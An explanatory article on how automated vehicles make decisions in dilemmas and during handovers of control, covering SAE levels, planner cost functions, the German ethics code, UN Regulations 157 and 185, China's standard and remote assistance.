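# How automated vehicles should decide in difficult driving situations and when control changes hands

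## What the vehicle has to decide, and when control changes hands

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that can do the whole driving task for at least part of a trip. Engineers build each ADS for certain roads, speeds and weather, and within those limits most of its work is routine, such as holding a lane, keeping a distance from other vehicles and stopping at red lights. In less routine situations, a crash may be unavoidable, the only way forward may break a traffic rule, or the system may be nearing a limit beyond which a person has to drive. Somebody must decide what the vehicle does in these situations, either when writing the software or on the spot.

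In an everyday case, an automated car comes up behind a cyclist on a country road. A solid double line, which drivers normally may not cross, runs down the middle, and the opposite lane is empty as far as the sensors reach. The car can stay behind the cyclist for several kilometres, squeeze past inside its own lane, or cross the line and leave a wide gap. Somebody has to decide how much delay a safer gap is worth and whether the car may break the traffic rule when nobody is coming. Because there is plenty of time to ask a person, somebody also has to decide whether the car should do so or may choose alone.

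In an emergency, there is no time to hand control to the person in the driving seat. Suppose that person is reading while the car travels along a motorway at 100 km/h, and a load falls off a lorry 40 metres ahead. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in under a second and a half. Braking hard on a dry road, at about 8 m/s², it would need 48 metres to stop, so it would hit the load at roughly 40 km/h even if it braked instantly. It could also swerve into the next lane, where a motorcyclist is riding. The car has to decide whether to accept a collision that endangers its occupant or shift some of the danger to the motorcyclist.

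### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

How much of this the person has to do depends on the level of automation. The usual scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an association of transport engineers. It runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car may be at Level 2 in town and at Level 3 in a motorway jam. It also describes the roles the designers intended for the person and the system, whatever people do in practice. A driver who doesn't watch the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The hard questions arise mostly at Levels 2 to 4.

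| Level | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver, at once |
| 3 | The system | The fallback user, after a takeover request |
| 4 | The system | The system, which must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop |

A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but only to assist the driver. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of approval rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), the system must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes are on the road, and must stop the car if the driver ignores its warnings. The regulation acknowledges that drivers supervise less as the system gets better, and that monitoring can detect physical signs of inattention but not, directly, a wandering mind.

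At Level 3 the person may look away but must stay ready to drive. SAE calls this person the fallback-ready user, shortened here to fallback user, and calls the signal to resume driving a takeover request. Under iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the edition that SAE issued jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, a Level 3 system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. In one example, a system that has lost a radar sensor slows the car and keeps driving while the person prepares. In another, a system built for traffic jams meets a crash scene and asks the person to steer around it. If the person never responds, a separate vehicle function may brake the car to a stop in its own path. Several seconds' notice works for a failing sensor but not for a load 40 metres away, which the Level 3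 system has to deal with itself.

A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal-risk condition without help. This condition is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue, and the driving that leads to it is called the minimal-risk manoeuvre. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over when there is a clear shoulder, but being able to do so only in some circumstances does not make them Level 4. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes the practical difference as whether a person who is prompted to drive must do so to maintain safety or only to reach the destination.

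All of this holds only inside the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the manufacturer built the system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs approval of driverless systems in the EU, lists rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, type of road and geographical area among the conditions that a system must recognise. The system must also anticipate leaving the domain. The manufacturer makes a safety decision when it sets the limits of the domain, long before any trip. For example, a company that excludes country roads does not have to program a response to the case of the cyclist and the double line.

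### How priorities enter the planning chain

An ADS makes decisions by repeating a series of steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and laser scanners collect data. Perception software identifies objects in the data and gives each a class, a position and a speed, and prediction software estimates where each object will go next. The trajectory planner then generates candidate paths with a speed profile for each, scores them and picks one, which the controllers turn into steering and braking.

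A vehicle's priorities cannot guide it properly if an earlier stage, such as perception, fails. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), describing the federal investigation, reports that the perception system detected the woman about six seconds before the collision but kept changing its classification, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and that the later modules never produced a usable plan to avoid her. A rule that protects pedestrians first would not have helped, because the system had not classified her as a pedestrian. Someone also has to decide what a vehicle should do about an object it cannot yet identify.

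Most priorities enter a vehicle's decisions without anyone calling them ethical. bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, gives the example of the gap a vehicle leaves beside a cyclist. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to a given person. A smaller gap raises the cyclist's risk by making a collision more likely, so the choice of gap already distributes risk.

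Inside the planner, priorities take the form of constraints and weights. A constraint is a condition that a trajectory must meet whatever its score. The score comes from a cost function, and a very simple one might be

*C* = *W* × (*p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + …) + *D*

where *p* is the probability of a collision with each person, *h* the harm it would do, *D* the delay in seconds and *W* the weight on safety. The planner picks the trajectory with the lowest *C*. With invented figures for the cyclist case, the result looks like this:

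| Manoeuvre | Total risk | Delay | Cost if *W* = 10,000 | Cost if *W* = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0.0040 | 0 s | 40 | 80 |
| Cross the double line | 0.0015 | 2 s | 17 | 32 |
| Stay behind | 0.0005 | 60 s | 65 | 70 |

With no constraint on the line, the car crosses it at either weight. If the programmer makes the double line a constraint, the car can't cross, and at the lower weight it squeezes past the cyclist, which is the most dangerous of the three options. It stays behind only when *W* is above about 17,000. Adding a second constraint, a minimum gap to cyclists, would also keep it behind. So a fixed rule that looks cautious on its own can leave the cyclist worse off, depending on the other weights and constraints.

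Training data can also build value judgments into a vehicle. Perception and prediction software learns from recorded driving, and Chen and colleagues note that the recordings come mostly from good weather, so performance may drop in rain or poor light. People who are poorly represented in the data get less protection, even though no line of code specifies this. The last source of value judgments is the threshold for asking for help. Designers who make a car call a person after ten seconds behind the cyclist take a different view of who should decide from designers whose car never calls.

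### The directions in which control can pass

Most people think of a change of control as the system handing over to the driver. The system issues a takeover request when it nears the limits of the conditions it was designed for or when a part fails. The handover is difficult because the driver has to take over just when driving has become hard.

Control also passes from driver to system. Usually the driver switches the system on, and the system must first check that conditions are within its domain. The driver can also lose control by default, as when a takeover request goes unanswered and the vehicle stops itself. Some designs limit when control can pass in either direction. The European Commission allows vehicles with both manual and fully automated modes to switch between them only at a standstill. SAE accepts that the maker of a Level 4 vehicle may prevent the user from taking over in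 an emergency, to reduce the risk of a crash.

A driverless vehicle can instead turn to remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises it or approves a manoeuvre. SAE's 2021 revision defined this separately from remote driving, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported, and the difference matters for responsibility. Under the EU rules, a remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre proposed by the system when the vehicle is at a standstill, but may not drive. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which records a proposal for guidance on the UN rules, similarly describes the person as supporting tactical functions, such as whether to overtake, while the system performs the entire driving task. A remote operator could therefore approve crossing the double line to pass a broken-down van, but under the EU rules a car would have to stop before it could get the same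 approval to pass a moving cyclist.

### Four ethical ideas

Judging by outcomes means that the right action is the one with the best overall results for everyone affected. Philosophers call this view consequentialism. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, counts everyone's well-being equally. It is easy to express as a cost function, since both add up effects into a total. On the motorway, the car would add up the injuries to the reader and the motorcyclist expected from each action and choose the action with the smallest total, regardless of who would be hurt.

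The second idea, deontology, is that people have duties they must not break, even for a better outcome. *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (Rhim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes it as judging right and wrong by a set of rules. It usually draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. On this view, it may be wrong to steer at the motorcyclist even if the total harm would be lower, because the swerve would use one person to save another, and a planner would represent the duty not to do this as a constraint.

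Fairness to the worst-off, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, means comparing options by how the person with the most to lose fares under each. Suppose one trajectory puts risks of 8 and 1 on two road users and another puts 5 on each. The first has the lower total risk, 9 against 10, but the second is fairer to the worst-off because nobody bears more than 5. This difference matters in practice for cyclists and pedestrians, who tend to bear the higher risk because they have no vehicle body to protect them.

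The last idea treats good judgement as a skill. Aristotle thought that a person of practical wisdom perceives what a situation calls for, and that no list of rules can replace this perception. An experienced driver who sees a child's ball roll into the road slows down before any child appears, but may not be able to say which principle applied. People who hold this view doubt that anyone can write the skill down. Whether a machine could learn it from examples is a separate question.

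Rhim and colleagues argue that human morality is plural and that no single doctrine captures it. That seems right as a description of people, but it gives an engineer little help, because a planner must still rank its trajectories. Their framework is also meant to explain moral reasoning, not to prescribe how vehicles ought to behave.

### Rules in advance or judgement in the case

These theories rest on an older question, familiar from law and medicine, of how much to decide by general rules and how much to leave to judgement in the particular case. People can read, test and object to a rule before it is applied, and a rule treats like cases alike. But its author cannot foresee every case, and the rule still applies where it fits badly. Judgement can take account of what the rule's author missed, but it is harder to predict and check, and it may be poor.

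Automated driving changes this comparison. A human driver in a sudden crash hardly judges. Rhim and colleagues put the reaction within about two seconds and call it reflexive, which is why observers seldom hold drivers morally accountable for it. A programmer has months to think but cannot see the situation. bidt also observes that one driver's decision affects one stretch of road, while similar software makes the same choice wherever it runs. Machine learning adds the option of a system that learns its responses from data and applies them to cases no programmer listed. Such a system is closer to judgement than to rules and, like judgement, is opaque.

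On 24 June 2026 the UNECE's vehicle forum adopted an international regulation for driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument by the manufacturer that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the drafters chose safety cases, audits and in-service monitoring over strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach leaves much to the assessors' judgement.

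### The German code of 2017

Germany gave the first official answer. In 2016 its transport minister appointed fourteen people, including philosophers, lawyers, engineers and a bishop, to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The commission's 2017 report contains twenty rules. Luetge (2017), a commission member, writes in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* that he knew of few if any earlier cases in which a broad code of ethics had preceded regulation. In August 2017 the government adopted an action plan to implement the rules (Bird & Bird, *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*).

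Under Rule 5, designers should keep dilemmas from arising, through defensive driving, better brakes and sensors, or a narrower field of use. Rule 7 covers the hazards that remain. It puts human life first and requires the software to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission had doubts about this rule because property damage, such as an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, could also harm people. It kept the rule, knowing it would sometimes be wrong, because engineers could build it with existing technology and it was expected to prevent the most harm in most cases. The place of animals is still in dispute. In May 2026, UN experts discussed a proposal from the group Sentient Futures to count animals as road users, and some asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects.

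Rule 8 covers genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The commission held that these depend on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, and cannot be "programmed such that they are ethically unquestionable". A court can excuse a driver afterwards in light of the circumstances, but the commission did not think that anyone could readily turn such verdicts into instructions beforehand. This is the code's most explicit defence of judgement, but it does not settle what the car on the motorway should do when the load falls. If its makers have written no rule for dilemmas, its ordinary braking and steering routines will determine what it does.

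Rule 9 does set limits for that moment. It prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, a ban that a 2021 German law took up, and it forbids offsetting victims against one another. It also allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission reconciled this permission with the ban on offsetting by comparing such programming to vaccination. Nobody knows before an accident who the victims will be, so a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, even that of the people it later harms. The argument depends heavily on the risk falling equally, but a program that steers away from larger groups protects bus passengers more than a lone cyclist. The commission refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several. Where several people were already in imminent danger,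 its members could not agree on whether the vehicle should minimize deaths.

Rule 9 also says that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not. This plainly protects a pedestrian on the pavement, but it is less clear whether it protects the motorcyclist, who is also part of the traffic. The European Commission's later wording is different and forbids a system from ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below the lives of those inside.

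Rule 16 requires that it always be clear whether the person or the system is in control, and that the vehicle record each handover. Under rule 17, designers must ensure that the need for an abrupt handover to the driver is "virtually obviated". Where there is no time to hand over, the explanatory part of the report leaves control with the vehicle. In the motorway case, this gives the decision to the machine, which is hard to reconcile with rule 8's statement that a machine cannot replace a responsible driver's moral judgement. The commission tries to avoid this problem through rule 5, which calls for preventing such situations, but the problem remains when prevention fails.

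Rule 19 requires the vehicle to reach a "safe condition" in an emergency without human help. The code does not define the term and calls for a common definition. None of its twenty rules deals with breaking a traffic law for a good reason, so the only guidance for the car behind the cyclist is rule 5's general instruction to drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

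## Giving the hard decision to a person

The German commission held that software cannot replace a responsible driver's moral judgement. If that is right, the natural design is a vehicle that handles routine driving and leaves the hard decisions to a person. Level 3 systems work this way by definition, and some driverless vehicles can call on a person at a remote location.

One argument for this design is that a person can explain a decision and be held responsible for it. If a driver crosses a double line to pass a cyclist, a police officer can ask why and reject the driver's reason, and a court can impose a fine. The officer cannot get a reason from a cost function, and the engineer who chose its weights did so months earlier, without seeing the cyclist.

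People can also make sense of situations that nobody listed in advance. An officer at a crash scene may wave cars through a red light or onto the wrong side of the road, using gestures that vary between officers. In July 2026 UN experts considered draft guidance on such instructions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, a system with a fallback user could respond appropriately by passing control to that person.

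The argument from consent applies to fewer cases but is harder to rebut. When the load falls onto the motorway, the driver might prefer to hit it rather than endanger the motorcyclist, and people are entitled to take such risks themselves. A manufacturer that programmed every car to do the same would impose the risk on buyers who had never agreed to it. But the driver's consent does not cover a child in the back seat, and it gives nobody the right to swerve at the motorcyclist.

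These arguments assume that the person is able to decide. Someone who gets control at the last moment may not be, so theorists of meaningful human control ask for more than a person holding the wheel. Regulators have tried to address this problem by specifying how the handover must happen.

### A handover under UN Regulation No. 157

The most detailed international rules are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). They cover automated lane keeping, in which the system steers and controls speed on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The speed limit rose from 60 km/h in the original 2021 version to 130 km/h in the text that has applied since 4 January 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*). The figures below come from the 2023 text. The Council of the EU listed the regulation among those open to amendment in June 2026. UN News'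 *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes that month's roughly 90 amendments as clarifications that keep existing rules applicable to automated vehicles.

When the system recognises a limit, it asks the driver to take over. The regulation calls this request a transition demand, and the manufacturer must declare in advance which types of situation will trigger it. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. The driver normally gets at least ten seconds to respond, after which the car should brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop, so the request must come more than 500 metres before the exit. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings,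 the system must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. A fault that stops the system from meeting the regulation also triggers an immediate request.

The request to take over combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops at once. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and include a vibration or similar physical signal, and it stays at that level until the request ends. Meanwhile the system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may stop the car only if the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the lane.

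The system has to monitor the driver throughout the trip to make sure someone is available to take over. It must make a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If fewer than two of these have confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds, the system warns the driver, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it must make a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep just after passing the check could go unnoticed for 30 seconds, then sleep through 15 seconds of warning and 10 seconds of the takeover request. In those 55 seconds, a car going 130 km/h would travel almost two kilometres before it began to stop.

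The driver can take over by holding the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating with enough force to override the system. During a takeover request, the driver can also take over just by taking hold of the wheel, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive. The test for attentiveness is stricter than the one for availability, because the driver's eyes must be on the road ahead or the mirrors, or the driver's head must be turned towards the driving task. A driver who is awake but reading a book could therefore count as available but not attentive. Neither test measures whether the driver has understood what is happening, and experiments are needed to find out whether ten seconds is long enough for that.

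If nobody takes over, the system starts the minimal-risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request began, except in a severe failure, when it may start at once. The system turns on the hazard lights and drives to the stopping place with the least risk in the circumstances. Systems approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, while others stop in their own lane. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off, and the driver must restart the engine before using it again.

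When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the system to act by itself. It treats a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent it, which at 100 km/h applies to any stationary obstacle closer than about 77 metres. The regulation lists a load falling from a truck among the events that call for a takeover request, but the load 40 metres ahead is close enough to be an emergency. The system may swerve out of its lane only if that is at least as safe for everyone as braking and would not hit another road user or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably. With a motorcyclist in the way, the car has to stay in its lane and brake. The most serious decision in the regulation therefore follows a fixed rule, and the system may delay giving up control until the danger has passed.

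### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UNECE's vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which cover automated driving much more broadly, from Level 3 upwards. They share their technical requirements, but countries that apply Regulation No. 185 recognise one another's approvals, while GTR No. 26 is a template for national law. A country that finds it cannot adopt the template is expected to tell the forum why, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator.

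Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News reported in June that the new rules would take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object. The earliest the regulation can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, and it fails only if more than a fifth of the countries object.

According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, the rules divide automated driving features into ADSF-1, which need a fallback user who will drive on request, and ADSF-2, which do not. Before an ADSF-1 passes control, it must verify that the fallback user is ready. If that person is missing or does not respond, the feature must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", the new name for a minimal-risk condition. An ADSF-2 must reach that condition without relying on anyone. Early draft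 guidance implied that an ADSF-2 could meet a lower standard when it stopped. In April 2026, SAE proposed a correction, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), that would require both classes to aim for a safe and lawful stopping place after leaving their operational design domain.

The new rules also test whether the user is "suitably engaged". An amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) bases part of this test on whether the user is looking at the area relevant to driving. The new rules rely less on numerical requirements than Regulation No. 157 does. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the January draft, found no quantitative performance requirements in it. A manufacturer would presumably have to defend its takeover times in the safety case, whereas Regulation No. 157 sets them at four and ten seconds. For an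 unavoidable collision, the draft requires the system to aim to reduce the severity but gives no guidance on whose injuries count for more.

Some participants already want more detail on handovers. In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, jointly proposed amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they argued that the text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. Several of their proposals, including escalating warnings and suspending on-board entertainment, resemble what Regulation No. 157 already requires. The amendments would also require the vehicle to head for a safe stop when there is too little time for a handover, and to tell the user promptly when it has called off a handover and why. The working group that will consider such changes first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until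 January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

### China's mandatory standard

China has gone further in turning the same ideas into binding national law. Its standard GB 44721-2026 applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China helped to draft the GTR, and a ministry said in a statement that the national rules would build on it with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). China's delegate had told the UN working party much the same in January (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

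In China, a Level 3 system must monitor the driver's ability to take over, as 蔺 (2026) reported in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*. The manufacturer must also explain the system's limits and the user's changing role outside the manual as well as in it, for example on its website or the vehicle's screen. Inspectors examine the manufacturer's safety organisation and safety case, and independent laboratories run track, road and simulation tests. China uses safety cases as the UN does, but adds confirmatory tests under national standards.

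The Chinese standard is stricter than Regulation No. 157 about what the system must do if nobody takes over. Every Level 3 system must be able to change lanes during the minimal-risk manoeuvre, whatever its top speed, and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The system must not prevent the fallback user from intervening during the manoeuvre. Level 4 systems must meet similar requirements and may also drive to a safe area away from the road.

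### Choices hidden in the design

All these rules leave some decisions to the people who design the handover, including how early the system should ask. An early request gives the person more time to understand the situation, but it can interrupt the trip for problems that might have resolved themselves. The right moment depends on what the person has been allowed to do in the meantime. BSI's *Fallback user* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines a fallback user as someone who can intervene within a time appropriate to the permitted activities. A company that lets drivers watch films has in effect promised to ask earlier than one that lets them only listen to the radio. For planned events, Regulation No. 157 requires that the car have room to stop safely even if the driver ignores every warning. The five-party proposal would allow a preliminary notice that does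 not count as the start of the handover, so a driver could put a book away before the handover began.

Designers must also decide whether the system keeps braking or steering while the person takes over. Suppose a driver takes the wheel in a bend and turns it too little. If the system stops steering at once, the car drifts outwards. Under Regulation No. 157, the system drives until it is deactivated, and no other function that steers or controls speed continuously may then take over automatically. Corrective steering may fade out gradually, and emergency braking stays on. The five-party proposal goes further by having the system reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and allowing it to increase control again if the vehicle begins to respond unsafely. This probably makes the first seconds safer, but it is hard to reconcile with the German code's requirement that it always be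 clear who is in control, because the driver and the system are both steering during that time.

A harder choice is whether to refuse control to a driver who seems unfit to have it. Refusal puts the safety of everyone nearby ahead of the driver's authority. It makes sense if a passenger wakes up and grabs the wheel in confusion, but it is dangerous if the driver has seen something that the sensors missed. Regulation No. 157 takes a middle course. Holding the wheel ends automated driving only if the driver is attentive. A firm enough movement of the wheel also ends it, and manufacturers must vary the force needed according to the driver's attentiveness, so a distracted driver may have to steer harder but is not locked out. The new UN rules lean further towards refusal by requiring a check of readiness first. The five-party proposal raises the concern that an ADSF-2 might seem obliged to begin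 a handover whenever a user asks, and would limit this to users whom the system judges available. Such checks can miss kinds of unfitness that they do not measure. For example, blinks and head movements can show that a driver is awake, but not that the driver is sober.

Finally, the system may be able to override a driver's dangerous input. According to the introduction to the United Nations text, the driver can override the system "at any time", but a later paragraph allows the system to weaken or suppress driver input that would cause an imminent collision. Some designs avoid this conflict between driver and system by taking away the driver's controls. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives disabling the manual controls during automated driving as an example of a safeguard against misuse under the draft UN rules.

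The system's power to suppress the driver's input weakens the argument from consent. A driver might steer towards the crash barrier to spare the motorcyclist, and the system may cancel that steering because it has made a collision with an obstacle imminent. A system that blocks most foolish swerves would also block this one, unless its designers found a way to tell them apart.

### The sequence as a decision procedure

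Put in order, and with the thresholds of Regulation No. 157, the handover looks like this:

1. If a collision is imminent, brake, or swerve if there is clear space and swerving is at least as safe. Do not start by asking the driver.
2. If there is no limit ahead, no relevant fault and an available driver, keep driving.
3. If there has been a severe failure, consider going straight to step 8.
4. Otherwise make a takeover request, stop any on-board entertainment and keep driving.
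5. Within four seconds, strengthen the warning and add a vibration.
6. If the driver takes the wheel and is attentive, or overrides the system firmly enough, hand over.
7. If the driver's input would itself cause an imminent collision, consider reducing or suppressing it.
8. If nobody has taken over after at least ten seconds, begin the minimal-risk manoeuvre, and let an attentive driver take over until the car stops.

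Where the regulation uses the word "consider", it permits something without requiring it, so two approved cars may behave differently. Avoiding a collision comes before consulting the driver, which comes before stopping. A designer who trusted people less could put the safe stop before the takeover request, so that the car would pull over whenever it reached one of its limits and let the driver continue from a standstill.

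The procedure also gives the driver no way to answer a question without taking over the driving. Under Regulation No. 157, a driver who switches on the indicator gets a takeover request, even if the driver only meant to tell the car to change lanes. A Level 3 car built on the same principle for country roads could not ask the driver whether to cross the double line and pass the cyclist. It would have to hand over all of the driving, with the risks a handover brings, to settle that one question.

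### Remote assistance

With remote assistance, a person outside the driverless vehicle makes the decision, while the vehicle still does the driving. Its designers have seen it as a counterpart to the takeover request. In comments on a draft for driverless urban shuttles by the European Commission (2021), the Commission's research centre raised the possibility of replacing the transition demand with a request to a control centre.

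The term is easily confused with other kinds of remote support. A British paper of October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, distinguishes four:

| Kind of support | What the remote person does |
|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated features until someone lifts the ban |
| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles without driving them |
| Remote assistance | Provides information while the system keeps driving |
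| Remote driving | Performs the driving task |

What a remote assistant may approve depends on the jurisdiction and the vehicle. The operating conditions in the 2021 shuttle draft included which crossings a vehicle would handle automatically, which would need human approval, and the process for other manoeuvres that needed a control centre's approval. The EU rules that followed allow such approvals only when the vehicle is at a standstill. When an operator lets a stopped shuttle cross a solid line to get round a broken-down van, the system still checks for oncoming traffic and decides when to go. The operator decides whether the van is a good enough reason to cross the line, which is the part of the decision that calls for a person's judgement.

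As in a handover, the designers have to decide how long the vehicle waits behind the van before it asks for remote help, and what it does if no answer comes. Staying put may be acceptable for a while if the shuttle is already stationary, but it blocks the road. The UN rules still have gaps here, and the British paper suggests that new requirements may be needed for vehicles that do not get the remote support they expect. China's standard covers remote assistance, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA has listed remote assistance as a possible chapter in new voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027.

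A remote assistant keeps some of the advantages of a human decision. The company can record who approved a manoeuvre and ask that person why. The assistant can often make sense of an odd scene, though only as far as the cameras and the connection allow. Nobody has to regain control of a moving car. But the assistant is not in the vehicle and cannot consent to a risk on the passengers' behalf. If passing the van exposes them to oncoming traffic, the assistant imposes that risk on them, much as a manufacturer would by programming the manoeuvre in advance.

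## Following fixed rules and stopping when they run out

Supporters of fixed rules want a legislature, rather than a remote assistant or a manufacturer, to decide how much risk a shuttle's passengers should run. They want those rules written in a text that people can read before the shuttle sets out. The vehicle follows the rules and stops in any situation they don't cover.

Germany's law on driverless vehicles shows how a public procedure can change the rules such vehicles follow. In May 2021 the transport committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, heard eight experts in public and then amended the government's bill. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), the committee took up an idea from talks with consumer advocates and gave passengers an emergency stop. It also changed the definition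 of a minimal-risk condition, which in the bill had covered the safety of other road users and third parties but not the people on board. Outsiders can seldom object to a company's cost function in this way. A published rule also applies to every make of car, so no manufacturer can attract buyers by protecting occupants in ways that endanger other people.

Fixed rules are also easier to test. American drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who work at the driving-technology company Mobileye, assume in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that society would accept machines only if they were a thousand times safer. Confirming this by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. A clean record can also mislead. The researchers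 prove that a system with an average of one accident in *N* hours has at least a 13% chance of driving *N* hours without one, and about a 37% chance if accidents are rare. A precise rule allows a mathematical proof of safety instead, at least for the planner's decisions. The argument is weaker if society would accept cars only twice as safe as human drivers, because by the same calculation the test would take only 60 million miles.

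### Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act

Section 1e, which parliament passed in 2021, lists what a driverless vehicle's equipment must be able to do. Most of the wording comes from the government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). The vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that prevents and reduces harm. If harm to one protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must take the importance of each into account and give human life the highest priority. Protected interests include life, health and property, so a shuttle that cannot avoid hitting either a parked car or a pedestrian must hit the car.

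If every option endangers a human life, the system may not weight the people further by personal characteristics, a rule that follows the German code of 2017. According to the official reasons for the bill, the section stops there because any rule for dilemmas must respect the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and life, and because a list of individual dilemmas would always have gaps. The government therefore preferred a general rule that sets a framework for the programming. This leaves many choices to the programmers, which is awkward for an approach meant to take such choices away from manufacturers.

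Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, identify two of the gaps. The Act does not define "personal characteristic", so it is unclear whether a vehicle may treat a jaywalker differently from a pedestrian obeying the law. It also does not say whether the number of people at risk may count. They find it plausible that the Act rules out offsetting lives, as Germany's constitutional court has done, but they want a clear statement from the public sector, not from companies. They criticise the rule as incomplete but do not object to having rules.

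A 2022 ordinance published by Germany's federal justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz) adds some detail. The vehicle must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers no one inside or outside it. If it could save its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it may not put protecting its occupants ahead of protecting those people. In the motorway case, the duty to avoid a collision would not require a driverless car to swerve at the motorcyclist, and the car could not treat the motorcyclist's life as worth less than its passenger's. But the ordinance does not specify how to compare a small risk to the motorcyclist with a near-certain injury to the passenger. A programmer still has to decide that, or have the car brake in its lane regardless of the odds.

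### How technical supervision can approve a manoeuvre

Section 1e separately requires a vehicle to put itself into a minimal-risk condition if, in the Library of Congress (2021) summary, "travel can be continued only by violating road traffic law". The vehicle can then ask its technical supervision for help. Despite the name, this is an individual person, because the government did not want an institution's internal organisation to interfere with the duties. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly and may look after several vehicles at once.

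For a shuttle stuck behind a broken-down van on a road with a solid line, the procedure is as follows:

1. The planner finds no lawful way past. The shuttle stops in the safest place it can and turns on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes possible manoeuvres to the supervisor, such as crossing the line, and sends data about the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal, and approves it if the data are good enough to judge by and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety.
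4. The shuttle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre, the shuttle must also check it. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the shuttle must refuse it and stay in or return to a minimal-risk condition. Either the supervisor or the shuttle can therefore veto a manoeuvre on safety grounds. The shuttle must also stop if it loses its radio connection to the supervisor.

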